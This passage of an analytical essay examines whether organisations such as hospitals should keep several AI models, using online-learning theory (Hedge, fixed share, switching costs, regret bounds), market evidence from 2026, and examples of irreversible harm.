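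Sharing an algorithm does harm only when the algorithm is moderately better than the firms' own rankings. If it is only slightly better, one firm may adopt it while the other doesn't, so the market keeps both ways of ranking. If it is much better, both firms gain from sharing it. The harm also depends on conditions that don't always hold. With 15 candidates and one common type of random error, the second firm did better using its rival's algorithm than using an independent ranking of equal accuracy.

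Where the harm does occur, it can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the total value of the people hired was about 4 per cent lower with the algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm's average fell from 0.552 to 0.551. They point out that such a loss could persist unnoticed.

### The factor-of-two limit

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that firms choosing their own rankings get at least half the total value they would get from the best possible choice of rankings. This holds for any number of firms and rankings, as long as the firms have reached an equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing its ranking alone.

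The proof starts with the people the firms would hire under the best choice of rankings. If at least half of those people's total value lies in candidates whom other firms hire earlier in the equilibrium, the equilibrium already achieves at least half of the best total. Otherwise, more than half of the value lies in candidates who are still available when the firm that would hire them under the best choice takes its turn. Each firm could then expect to get its part of that value by switching to the ranking it would use under the best choice. Since no firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

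The limit can't be lower in general. Suppose there are two good candidates of nearly equal value and a great many worthless ones. One ranking always puts the best candidate first but orders everyone else at random. Another puts both good candidates near the top, mixed with worthless ones. If every firm uses the first ranking, the firms almost certainly hire only one good candidate between them, although they would hire both with the second. Still, no firm gains by switching rankings on its own.

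Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture in such markets doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Their conclusion is reasonable for a stable market, especially as the losses in the worked examples are far below half. But the proof assumes that a ranking is at least as likely to order any two candidates correctly as incorrectly. If the correct order can be half as likely as the incorrect one, the limit on the loss rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 5. If rankings can be arbitrarily wrong, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

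A distribution shift could cause this kind of failure by making a shared algorithm systematically rank some people in the wrong order. The factor of two therefore offers little reassurance about the danger that a minority share is meant to guard against. The proof also assumes that nobody has negative value to a firm. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that if some hires cost more than they produce, the best possible total value can be positive while the total at equilibrium is negative, and a ratio can't measure that loss.

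### Profiting from what rivals miss

But competition also encourages variety. Hedden and Raghavan argue that a firm can profit from good candidates whom its rivals overlook. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) analyses this incentive for people who use AI tools to produce content. Each producer earns less when others produce the same thing. Stronger competition leads to more variety, but still less than would be best for the producers as a group.

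A made-up case with two producers explains the shortfall. Each chooses between a popular type of content that earns 1 and a less popular type that earns 0.6, and if both choose the same type, they split its earnings. Suppose both choose at random with the same probabilities. When each chooses the popular type 87.5 per cent of the time, neither can gain by changing how often it does so, but their combined earnings would be highest on average at 62.5 per cent. Both choose the popular type too often because each counts what it earns from that type but not what it takes from the other producer.

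Raghavan tested the theory with language models playing Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if it is valid and nobody else gives it. The best model depended on how much competition there was, and the results suggested that models that do worse alone would still keep some of the market. This supports the idea that markets preserve minority models, but only where being different is an advantage, and a hospital gains nothing from having a different alarm from the hospital in the next town.

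The incentive may also weaken if AI systems make the choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of simulated freight markets, cites experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded choosing differently, while people diversified. In the study's own simulations, prices, capacities and ratings responded to what the AI agents did. On the first day, the agents' choices were extremely similar, but how long this lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on which models were used.

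### The market for AI models in 2026

The lead among general-purpose AI models changes often. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year from March 2023, and no later model has led for even four months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

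The number of these changes overstates the variety of suppliers. In Epoch AI's scores, the record passed from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and then GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Six of the seven came from OpenAI and one from Google. But rivals were close behind. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, with a margin of error of several points. A customer who used Hedge to choose among the leading companies would have had little reason to drop any of them.

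Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, add another kind of variety because users can keep running them even if the developer shuts down. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier estimate.

The lag is longer on some other measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for a visual reasoning test on furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions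 developers can't see. Public tests may therefore make open models look closer to the leaders than they are. An organisation that lost access to every closed model could still use an open model roughly as good as the leader of four to ten months earlier, if it had the computers to run it.

Some IT teams also avoid long commitments to one model so that they can change providers, according to several business leaders cited in Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026). This evidence is anecdotal, and it doesn't show that switching is easy. A team that uses a chatbot to draft text can probably change within a day, while a hospital would have to test the new model on its own patients, connect it to its records and retrain staff.

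Overall, the evidence on general-purpose models suggests much more strongly that the market maintains variety by itself than that it locks customers in. No supplier has stayed far enough ahead for long enough to deprive the others of the business they need to survive. But test scores don't measure how people divide their use among models, and a new model can take the top position without many customers switching to it. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so the leading models may fail together.

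The variety also depends on the leading companies' models staying close in quality. If one company moved far ahead for several years, customers who chose by test scores would have good reason to leave the others. Lock-in can also occur in products built for a particular job, however varied the general-purpose models underneath them are. The 156 employers that screened applicants through pymetrics all relied on that one vendor's games.

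Markets are most likely to neglect variety that mainly benefits people other than the buyer. A hospital has a reason to pay for a tested backup model because the hospital itself is protected. It gets much less of the benefit from publishing how several models compared on its patients, or from giving a struggling supplier just enough business to survive. Spending public money on those two activities would probably do more good than requiring every organisation to use several models.

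### A caution about extra weight for minorities

A correction can also go too far. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. People in a majority and a minority group repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to, who are mostly in their own group. Everyone eventually agrees. The paper measures success by how close the shared belief is to the plain average of what everyone first observed.

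Without the AI system, segregation gives the majority too much influence. If two thirds of people belong to the majority, its influence on the final belief is 67 per cent when the groups mix freely, which is the right amount, and rises towards 80 per cent as they separate. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, when people rely on the AI system only a little, giving the minority more than half of the training weight helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. If the groups mix well, there is little bias to correct, and the extra weight creates a new one. If they hardly mix, too little information passes between them to stop the correction from going too far.

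In a highly segregated society, if the AI system updates quickly, almost no choice of training weights improves the result across all the levels of segregation and reliance on AI considered. A range of weights improves it across all those levels if the system updates slowly enough.

These results concern groups of people who influence one another's beliefs, rather than models that are scored separately. The results therefore don't imply that a minimum weight for minority models would backfire, but they suggest that a regulator should measure how much variety a market already has before deciding how much to add.

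## What it costs to keep several models, and when it pays

In the two-model example, using a sharing rate of 1 per cent to keep a minority model is worthwhile if the chance of a swap exceeds about 3 per cent. That threshold accounts for the worse predictions some patients get before the swap, but not for the work of running the second model, connecting it to the service's records, testing it and keeping some staff able to use it.

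### The costs one by one

At a sharing rate of 1 per cent, the minority model settles at 2.7 per cent of the weight, which is five or six of the service's 200 weekly patients. If it misjudges 60 per cent of its patients and the leader misjudges 20 per cent, this adds about two misjudged patients a week, and about 400 over the first 200 weeks. Real competing models usually have closer error rates. If the minority model misjudged 25 per cent and the leader 20 per cent, the same share would add one misjudged patient every four weeks.

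The cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to the number of models, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). A customer who pays per request can choose a much cheaper second model, because prices vary widely. In Taberner-Miller's tests, the most expensive model cost 530 times as much as the cheapest, so sending every request to both would have added about 0.2 per cent to the bill for the most expensive alone, while adding a second model at the same price would have doubled it.

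Spare capacity is a separate expense. A forum post, *Economics of Claude 3 inference*, describes an old, very large model with rare but huge peaks in demand. Computers can't serve anyone while they are loading that model or switching back to another. Similarly, if a hospital's standby model must be ready to take over for every patient within an hour, the computers reserved for it do little in ordinary weeks.

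Recent evidence on integration and staff skills comes from the US Department of Defense, which barred Anthropic's products in March 2026 and allowed six months to phase them out. Replacing the model itself takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but the systems and habits built around it take much longer to change. The software company Palantir had to rebuild parts of a system for intelligence analysis and targeting, and some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, as Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

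The move went faster than that. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Department of Defense was on course to move all its classified work off Anthropic's models by October, about seven months after the order. A hospital without a deadline or a direct order might well take longer.

Staff also have to learn which errors a new model makes. People who have used a model for months know which of its answers need a second look. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official interviewed by Scientific American, worries that staff may trust a replacement too readily at first. According to the magazine, they will also be checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. If a service changes models, its staff have to adjust once, but if they use two, they have to keep both sets of errors in mind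 all the time.

Each model also needs its own safety tests. The department approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work only after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Testing also has to be repeated, because developers withdraw hosted models. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, after which requests to the model fail. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1, a version dated August 2025, after a year and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. Over 200 weeks, a service that kept a model like these on standby would have to replace it and test the replacement about three times.

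Other hosts also retire models. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* reports that 29 models were due to be removed from Microsoft's platform in eight weeks, 20 of them with no listed replacement.

Finally, a service that splits its work between systems loses economies of scale. Connecting a model to patient records takes about as much work for 200 patients a week as for 20,000, and the same is true of most testing. A second model therefore costs much more per patient for one hospital than for a hundred hospitals that share it.

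### Three kinds of weight and their prices

These costs differ between giving a model a share of use, keeping it as a tested standby and storing a copy. Fixed share's guarantee holds only if the model still exists, the service measures the model's losses, and reliance shifts to the model once it becomes better.

| Form | Main costs | Time to take over | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use | Full upkeep, and worse answers for some patients | At once where staff already use it, weeks elsewhere | All three |
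| Tested standby | Most of the upkeep, but no worse answers | Days to weeks, if staff have rehearsed | The model and its scores, but people must decide to move |
| Stored copy | Very little | Probably months, if it needs integration and approval | Only the model |

A service with a standby model can use a rule to decide when to switch. It calculates fixed-share weights for both models and uses only the model with the larger weight. In the two-model example, this rule loses about 87 units over 400 weeks, compared with 91.8 for fixed share itself, because no patient gets the lower-weighted model's estimate. The worst-case guarantee no longer applies because the choice is predictable, but that matters little for hospital patients.

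Anthropic, for example, has committed to storing the parameters of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and calls this a low-cost step. *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, notes that the promise would end with the company and suggests arranging for others to preserve the models after that.

The promise does little for a hospital in any case, because the company holds the file and the hospital can't run it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying subscribers can still use Claude Opus 3, which the company retired in January 2026, and that developers can apply for access. Anthropic doesn't commit to doing this for every model.

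A stored copy is more useful if the service holds the model file, as it can with an open-weight model, and keeps past patients' inputs and outcomes. The service can then run the copy on data from last month's patients and find out within days how well it would have done. But even if the copy does well, the service still has to train staff and get the model approved, and software written for newer systems may no longer run it well.

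### Paying to see the scores

Theorists have worked out how much a learner loses when it can't afford every model's score. Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer (2013), in *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice*, study a learner that may consult only $M$ of $N$ models in each round. It follows one model, picked at random with Hedge's weights as the probabilities, and also scores $M-1$ others picked at random. Its expected regret against the best single model is at most

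$$2\sqrt{\frac{N}{M}\,T\ln N}.$$

With five models, scoring two a week instead of all five raises this bound by 58 per cent and cuts model runs by 60 per cent. That may be worthwhile when computing is the main expense. It doesn't reduce integration costs, because the second model changes from week to week and all five must stay ready.

A service can also score fewer cases. Wei and colleagues prove that if a learner sees all the models' scores on only $m$ of $T$ cases, its regret bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt{T/m}$, so scoring one case in a hundred makes the bound ten times as large. In their experiment, scoring twenty times as many prompts reduced regret to a ninth, while the formula would give a reduction to between a quarter and a fifth.

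If each score has a price $c$, measured in the same units as loss, the learner has to choose how many to buy. Leaving out constants, the total is

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt m} + c\,m,$$

which is smallest at $m = (T/2c)^{2/3}$. Both terms are then proportional to $T^{2/3}$. Without a price, regret would grow only like $\sqrt T$. For the 104,000 patients whom the service sees in ten years, the formula recommends scoring about one in 75 if a score costs as much as a misjudged patient, and about three in ten if it costs a hundredth of that.

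*Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) shows that the $T^{2/3}$ rate applies only in the worst case. When conditions are stable and one model is clearly best, the total loss of the paper's first algorithm from learning and buying scores grows only like $\ln T$, because the algorithm buys few scores once it has enough evidence to identify the best model. At each step it chooses separately which model to use and which models to observe, so it can represent a service that often tests a standby model without ever using it.

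Buying few scores while conditions are stable is risky if those conditions may change. These bounds compare the learner with one fixed policy, so they don't guarantee that a learner which has nearly stopped buying scores will detect a shift in time. A service that needs to detect shifts should keep buying a small, regular sample of scores, even when the results have become predictable.

### Paying to change models

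Under fixed share, reliance can shift between models every week without penalty, but the Pentagon's experience suggests that a change can take months of work. In the theory of switching costs, a learner incurs a fixed penalty each time it switches models between rounds.

How much switching costs matter depends on which losses the learner sees. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves that if each switch adds 1 to the loss and the learner sees only the loss of the model it used, the best achievable regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. If the learner sees every model's loss, the order stays at $\sqrt T$. Over 520 weeks, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret is about 65 in the first case and 23 in the second.

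In the proof, every model's loss follows the same unpredictable path, except that the best model's is always lower by a small amount ε. Staying with one model doesn't show whether it is the best. The only evidence comes from changing models and comparing the losses just before and after. Finding the best model takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ changes, while staying with a wrong one loses $\varepsilon T$. When ε is about $T^{-1/3}$, both come to about $T^{2/3}$, so a learner can't avoid a loss of that size by changing models more or less often.

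Running a second model on the same patients avoids this problem, because a difficult week then shows up in both scores.

Cheng, Zhou and Ji (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs*, calculate how many extra scores this takes. With $K$ models and $B$ extra observations, the order of regret stays at $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ until $B$ itself reaches that size. After that it falls as

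$$T\sqrt{K/B}.$$

For five models and 520 weeks, roughly the first 110 extra weekly scores make no difference to the order. One extra score every week lowers the figure from about 111 to 51, and scoring all four other models every week lowers it to about 25. These numbers leave out constants and logarithms, so only their ratios mean much. They suggest that an occasional comparison helps little, and that regularly scoring one extra model gives much of the benefit of scoring them all.

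Most simple methods limit changes by using one model throughout each block of weeks. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) proves that this isn't quite the best possible. Gan's method changes models at random times within a block and gives the most weight to results close to a change, which reduces regret by a factor of order $(\ln T)^{2/3}$. A hospital that changes models could similarly compare the last weeks of the old model with the first weeks of the new one, before the mix of patients has had time to change.

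A learner that sees all the scores can still respond to shifts when changes are expensive. Daniely and Mansour (2019), in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization*, give a method whose regret on every stretch of $L$ rounds is of order

$$\sqrt{(D+1)\,L\,\ln(NT)},$$

where $D$ is the cost of one change. If retraining staff does as much harm as eight weeks of complete failure, $D$ is 8 and the bound is three times what it would be if changes were free. *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for tracking regret, which stays at its usual rate up to logarithmic factors. It also shows that an older family of methods, designed to change rarely, can have regret proportional to $T$ after a single change in the best choice.

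The number of changes also depends on how a service applies the fixed-share weights. If it draws a model at random each week, with 2.7 per cent of the weight on the minority model, it will change models about five times in every hundred settled weeks. If each change counts as one unit of loss, that adds about ten units over 200 weeks, five times the loss from worse predictions. The service can instead change models only when the current model's weight falls, with a probability equal to the proportional fall. This keeps each model's probability of use the same but requires no changes in settled weeks. For a health service with many hospitals, this amounts to giving the minority model to the same few hospitals throughout.

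A service that can run only five models must drop one to try another, and may then have to do without a reliable model until the next date for changes. Balancing the two parts of the bound that Li and Li prove for their algorithm suggests that a service treating 200 patients a week should revise its list of models every two or three months if ten new models appear over ten years. This calculation leaves out constants and the work of approval, so the right interval for a hospital is probably longer.

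### The break-even probability with upkeep

Upkeep can now go into the two-model example. Let $c$ be the extra loss from worse predictions before a shift, $u$ the upkeep per week, $H$ the number of weeks before the shift, $s$ the loss that the minority model saves afterwards, and $q$ the chance that it still works after the shift. Keeping the model pays if the probability of a shift is above

$$p^* = \frac{c + uH}{q\,s}.$$

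With a sharing rate of 1 per cent, $c$ is 2.0 and $s$ is about 70. Suppose upkeep is 0.05 a week, equivalent to misjudging ten more of the 200 weekly patients. For a service that would pay £1,000 to prevent one such error, this is equivalent to spending about half a million pounds a year. Over 200 weeks, upkeep adds 10 units.

A shift may also make both models fail, since models tend to make similar mistakes. In the last column, the minority model fails along with the leader in six shifts out of ten, so $q$ is 0.4.

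| What the service keeps | Loss before the shift | Saving if the model works | Break-even, model always works | Break-even, model fails six times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% sharing, no upkeep | 2 | 70 | 3% | 7% |
| 1% sharing, with upkeep | 12 | 70 | 17% | 43% |
| Tested standby, with upkeep | 10 | 74 | 14% | 34% |

The standby row assumes that the service restarts Hedge with equal weights eight weeks after the swap. Keeping a model on standby does slightly better than giving it a share of use, because it spares patients the worse predictions and the restart immediately gives the new best model half the weight.

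If the service counts upkeep and worse predictions for all 400 weeks, whether or not a swap happens, the two figures that include shared failure and upkeep rise to about 33 and 80 per cent. The purchase looked obvious before upkeep and shared failure were included, but with them the decision is close.

Even these figures overstate the value of the minority model, because they compare it with a service that stays with the failing leader for most of 200 weeks. A real service would buy a replacement, so the standby saves only the time needed to get one. Suppose a standby takes over in two weeks, and a replacement of the same quality takes as long as it did in the Pentagon's case or as long as the contractor estimated.

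| Time to buy and approve a replacement | Saving from a standby | Break-even, upkeep 0.05 | Break-even, upkeep 0.01 | Upkeep 0.01, standby fails six times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 weeks | 11.2 | 89% | 18% | 45% |
| 52 weeks | 20.0 | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| 78 weeks | 30.4 | 33% | 7% | 16% |

At the higher upkeep, a standby that fails six times in ten can't be worth keeping unless a replacement takes well over a year. The table also assumes a very large difference between a good and a bad model, 0.4 a week. With a difference of 0.1, every percentage would be four times as high.

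So a standby is worth keeping where replacement is slow, a failed model does a lot of harm and upkeep is low. A single hospital often won't meet these conditions. If 20 hospitals of the same size share a standby whose upkeep doesn't grow with the number of patients, each hospital's share of the upkeep falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the break-even probability in the 30-week case falls from 89 per cent to about 4 per cent.

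### The case for using one system

All these calculations assume that the money spent on upkeep would otherwise do nothing, but a service that standardises on one system can spend it on improving that system. If the same budget would pay for faster laboratory results that reduce the leader's loss by 0.1 a week, upkeep should be counted as a loss of 0.1 a week, which raises the break-even probability for sharing with upkeep from 17 to 31 per cent. Patients would also benefit from the faster results every week, but from the standby only if a shift came.

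Testing is more thorough when it is concentrated on one model. Suppose a service can check 3,000 cases by hand, and a model has a dangerous fault that appears once in a thousand cases. Checking all 3,000 on that model gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault. Splitting the checks equally between two models gives only a 78 per cent chance of seeing such a fault in a given model. Hospitals that use the same model also add to a shared record of its rare errors, and a correction found at one helps patients at the others.

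When hospitals share the same alarm, a nurse who moves between them already knows when to distrust it, and nobody has to explain to a family why their hospital used the weaker model. If accurate models make similar mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found, the service would give up these benefits for a second model that will probably fail on many of the same patients. Where a replacement takes only weeks, any ongoing spending on a rival would be hard to justify.

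 The argument is strongest for routine tasks with stable conditions, quick feedback and several suppliers ready to step in.

The case for standardising on one model is weaker where leaving a supplier is slow, and standardisation can cause that slowness. The Pentagon's classified networks had only one large language model publicly known to be in use, and the department needed months to leave it. Much of the benefit of standardising comes from the parts around the model, such as the screen that staff see, the format of the records and the procedure for testing. A service can standardise those and keep the model replaceable. Lowering the cost of a change from 8 to 3 reduces the regret in Daniely and Mansour's bound by a third, and it requires no upkeep for a second model. The service would still have to learn a new model's errors, so some of the cost of changing remains.

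### Who could pay for a second model

Buyers can pay for variety by contracting with several suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but the contracts alone didn't give it a ready replacement for Claude on its classified networks. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it was pursuing several language models. By the end of August, its general AI portal offered Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and ChatGPT, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Staff who work by typing questions into one of these chatbots can switch to another the same day if they lose it, but software built around one model's behaviour would still need rebuilding.

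Portability rules make it cheaper to leave a supplier. The main one for American federal agencies is a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It tells agencies to consider data portability and whether systems will work together in the long term, to avoid costly dependence on one vendor. A legal analysis on JD Supra lists recommended terms for tenders, including knowledge transfer, portable data and models, and transparent prices. The rules have applied since 1 October 2025, according to Centre Law Group's *Current OMB Requirements for Federal AI Use and Procurement*.

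The Pentagon's move away from Claude doesn't show whether such terms work, because Anthropic's contract dates from before the rules took effect. A fair test would compare how long agencies take to change suppliers under old and new contracts.

In the European Union, the Data Act has required cloud providers since September 2025 to let customers move to a competitor. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has also required financial firms to consider whether a supplier of an important IT service would be hard to replace, and to have a plan for leaving it. The act doesn't require them to keep a second supplier running. Having a plan, and perhaps rehearsing it, costs less than keeping a tested standby, but the switch takes longer.

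Governments can also fund models directly. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model built with public money. Anyone can keep a copy, so no company can withdraw it. Only a test on a particular hospital's patients would show whether it could replace a leading model there.

Developers' promises to preserve retired models cost the public nothing, but they protect researchers more than users. They would do more to keep users' systems running if they let customers with critical systems keep using a retired model for a fee, or gave them more than 60 days to switch to another model. Because serving more models costs more, these customers would have to pay most of the cost, and their willingness to pay would show how much they value the older model.

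Public money would probably be best spent on a standby model that many hospitals share, because sharing lowers each hospital's upkeep costs enough that even a small chance of needing the model can justify them.

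## Irreversible harm and models that are themselves dangerous

The break-even calculations add up losses over several years, so many slightly bad weeks can count for as much as one terrible week. That makes sense if the service can recover from any single week. But some harms are too large or too permanent to recover from, and minimizing total regret may be the wrong goal for them.

### What a regret bound permits

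Hedge's guarantee assumes that no week's loss exceeds 1. If a single week can be $M$ times as bad, the bound grows in proportion:

$$R_T \le M\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

For five models over 208 weeks, this is $12.9M$. So however bad the worst possible week is, the guarantee allows about a dozen of them. To bring its guaranteed average extra loss down to 0.06 a week, the service would need four years if $M$ is 1 and about 40,000 years if $M$ is 100.

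Some newer regret bounds hold even when losses have no maximum. Moulin and colleagues assume only a limit on the average squared loss, and their regret is still of order $\sqrt{T}$. In *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, Shibukawa and Ito (2026) make the weaker assumption that the average of the loss raised to the power $1+\epsilon$ is limited, where $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1. The best possible regret then grows like $T^{1/(1+\epsilon)}$. For 104,000 patients, ignoring constants, that is about 320 if $\epsilon$ is 1 and 36,000 if it is 0.1, when extreme losses can be far more common.

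The algorithms in both papers cut off or ignore extreme losses when they update the weights, because one freak result could otherwise distort the weights for a long time. This is sensible if the extreme loss was bad luck, but if the loss revealed a dangerous fault in the model, the service should react more strongly than usual.

When a harm can't be repaired, the goal is to maximize the chance of never suffering it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round instead of adding up losses. They point out that the usual goal, an average regret that shrinks towards zero, implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible.

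Suppose one model never causes a disaster, but the service's choices carry a risk of 1 in 101 in the first week, 1 in 102 in the second, and so on. The average weekly risk shrinks towards zero. Over 900 weeks the risks add up to only 2.3, well within Hedge's guarantee of 26.9. But the chance of getting through all 900 weeks is

$$\frac{100}{101}\times\frac{101}{102}\times\cdots\times\frac{999}{1000} = 10\%,$$

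and it keeps falling towards zero.

The weekly score may give no warning either. As Plaut and colleagues note, people see whether a catastrophe happened, and perhaps some close calls, but not how likely it was. A model with a 1 per cent weekly chance of disaster has a 13 per cent chance of going 200 weeks without one. Until the first disaster, neither Hedge nor fixed share will reduce the model's weight because of this risk.

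Nor can a learner safely find out by trying each model. Plaut and colleagues instead let it ask a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI system. They prove that in general, a learner that doesn't ask constantly is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one case is usually safe in similar cases, the learner's total regret against the mentor and its rate of asking can both approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic idea as acting alone in familiar situations and asking for help in unfamiliar ones. A hospital could likewise consult its second model, or a doctor, in unfamiliar cases. Fixed share would send the second model a small share of ordinary cases, where it is least needed.

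*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a learner that has no mentor but can decline to act. The paper's cautious algorithm achieves low average regret if all cases come from one fixed distribution, a condition that fails under a distribution shift.

*Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning* (Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao, 2018) shows that when regret includes a penalty for variability, worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$, because the learner's switching between options adds to the variability. *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms* (2024) cites a similar impossibility result by Even-Dar and colleagues for learning from expert advice. So no learner can guarantee in general that this regret, averaged per round, becomes negligible over time.

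### How much fast recovery is worth

In the two-model example, fixed share at a rate of 1 per cent took 16 weeks to change models after the swap, while Hedge took 200. A rehearsed standby might take two weeks. Suppose that the failing leader has some chance of causing irreparable harm in each week before the changeover, and that the other model is safe. The table shows the chance of escaping that harm, treating each changeover as a single switch.

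| Weekly chance of irreparable harm | Hedge, 200 weeks | Fixed share, 16 weeks | Standby, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 85% | 98% |
| 10% | almost 0 | 19% | 81% |
| 50% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 25% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fast recovery is very valuable when a failing model does moderate harm for weeks before anything irreparable happens. It does not help a society that does not survive the first failure. Such a society would need protection in place beforehand, and that protection depends on how it divides its reliance among models.

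### Blending, dividing people and drawing lots

A weight of 50 per cent on each of two models can mean averaging their outputs for every patient, giving each model half of the patients, or tossing a coin and using the selected model for everyone. In the theory, the last two have the same expected loss, but their worst cases differ.

Suppose 1,000 patients each need 10 mg of a drug, and anything above 15 mg is dangerous. Model A recommends 10 mg, but Model B has developed a fault that nobody has noticed and recommends too much.

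| Use of the two models | Patients in danger if B recommends 18 mg | Patients in danger if B recommends 30 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two doses | 0 | 1,000 |
| Half of the patients each | 500 | 500 |
| One model for everyone, by coin toss | 0 or 1,000 | 0 or 1,000 |

Averaging is the best option for the smaller error, because everyone gets 14 mg, but it is terrible for the larger one, because everyone gets 20 mg. Only dividing the patients between the models guarantees that half of them are safe whatever Model B recommends. A third model would allow a better blend, because the median is 10 mg if two of the three models recommend that dose, however large the third model's error is.

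Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives a starker example. Everyone in a community has caught a fatal disease, "x-pox". One of two treatments cures it, but nobody knows which, and there is no time for a trial. Taking both is fatal. If everyone gets the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If half the community gets one treatment and half gets the other, exactly half survive.

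If the treatments are equally likely to work, giving everyone the same one and dividing the community both lead to 500 deaths per 1,000 people on average. If treatment A has a 55 per cent chance of being the right one, giving it to everyone reduces the average to 450. Dividing the community equally then means 50 more expected deaths but rules out everyone dying. Manski thinks there are reasonable arguments for either choice. The case for dividing is stronger if people fall ill in two waves, since the first wave reveals which treatment works in time for the second.

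Whether 500 certain deaths are better than an even chance of 1,000 deaths or none is a question of values. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) shows that correlation between people's risks changes the chance that many die together, even when the average number of deaths stays the same. If one person has a 1 in 2 chance of dying and another a 1 in 4 chance, the average is always 0.75 deaths, but the chance that both die is 1 in 8 if the risks are independent and up to 1 in 4 if they are closely linked. Using one model for everyone links people's risks in this way.

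Most people seem to care about this. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* reports on a choice between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of $N$ and an independent $1/N$ risk of death for each member. Both options mean one death on average, but with independent risks in a large group there is a 26 per cent chance of two or more. Most answers showed aversion to the larger disasters. Bernard and colleagues caution that it isn't obvious a society should share this aversion.

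Some may also object that it is unfair to treat similar patients differently. Manski discusses the possible preference for equal treatment in a later work, *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2025). If a lottery decides who gets which model, everyone faces the same risk beforehand, but people will still know afterwards that the neighbouring ward had the model that worked. Unequal treatment is easier to defend when nobody knows which model is better than when a hospital gives one in ten patients a model it believes is worse.

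### When any one model can do great harm

Dividing patients limits the damage because a faulty model harms only the patients it serves. An AI agent that can change records throughout a hospital system may do just as much damage with 1 per cent of the work as with all of it. If each of $N$ such models has an independent probability $p$ of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

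$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each of ten models independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent. Giving every model a minimum weight makes things worse here, because a dangerous model poses the full danger even at the smallest weight.

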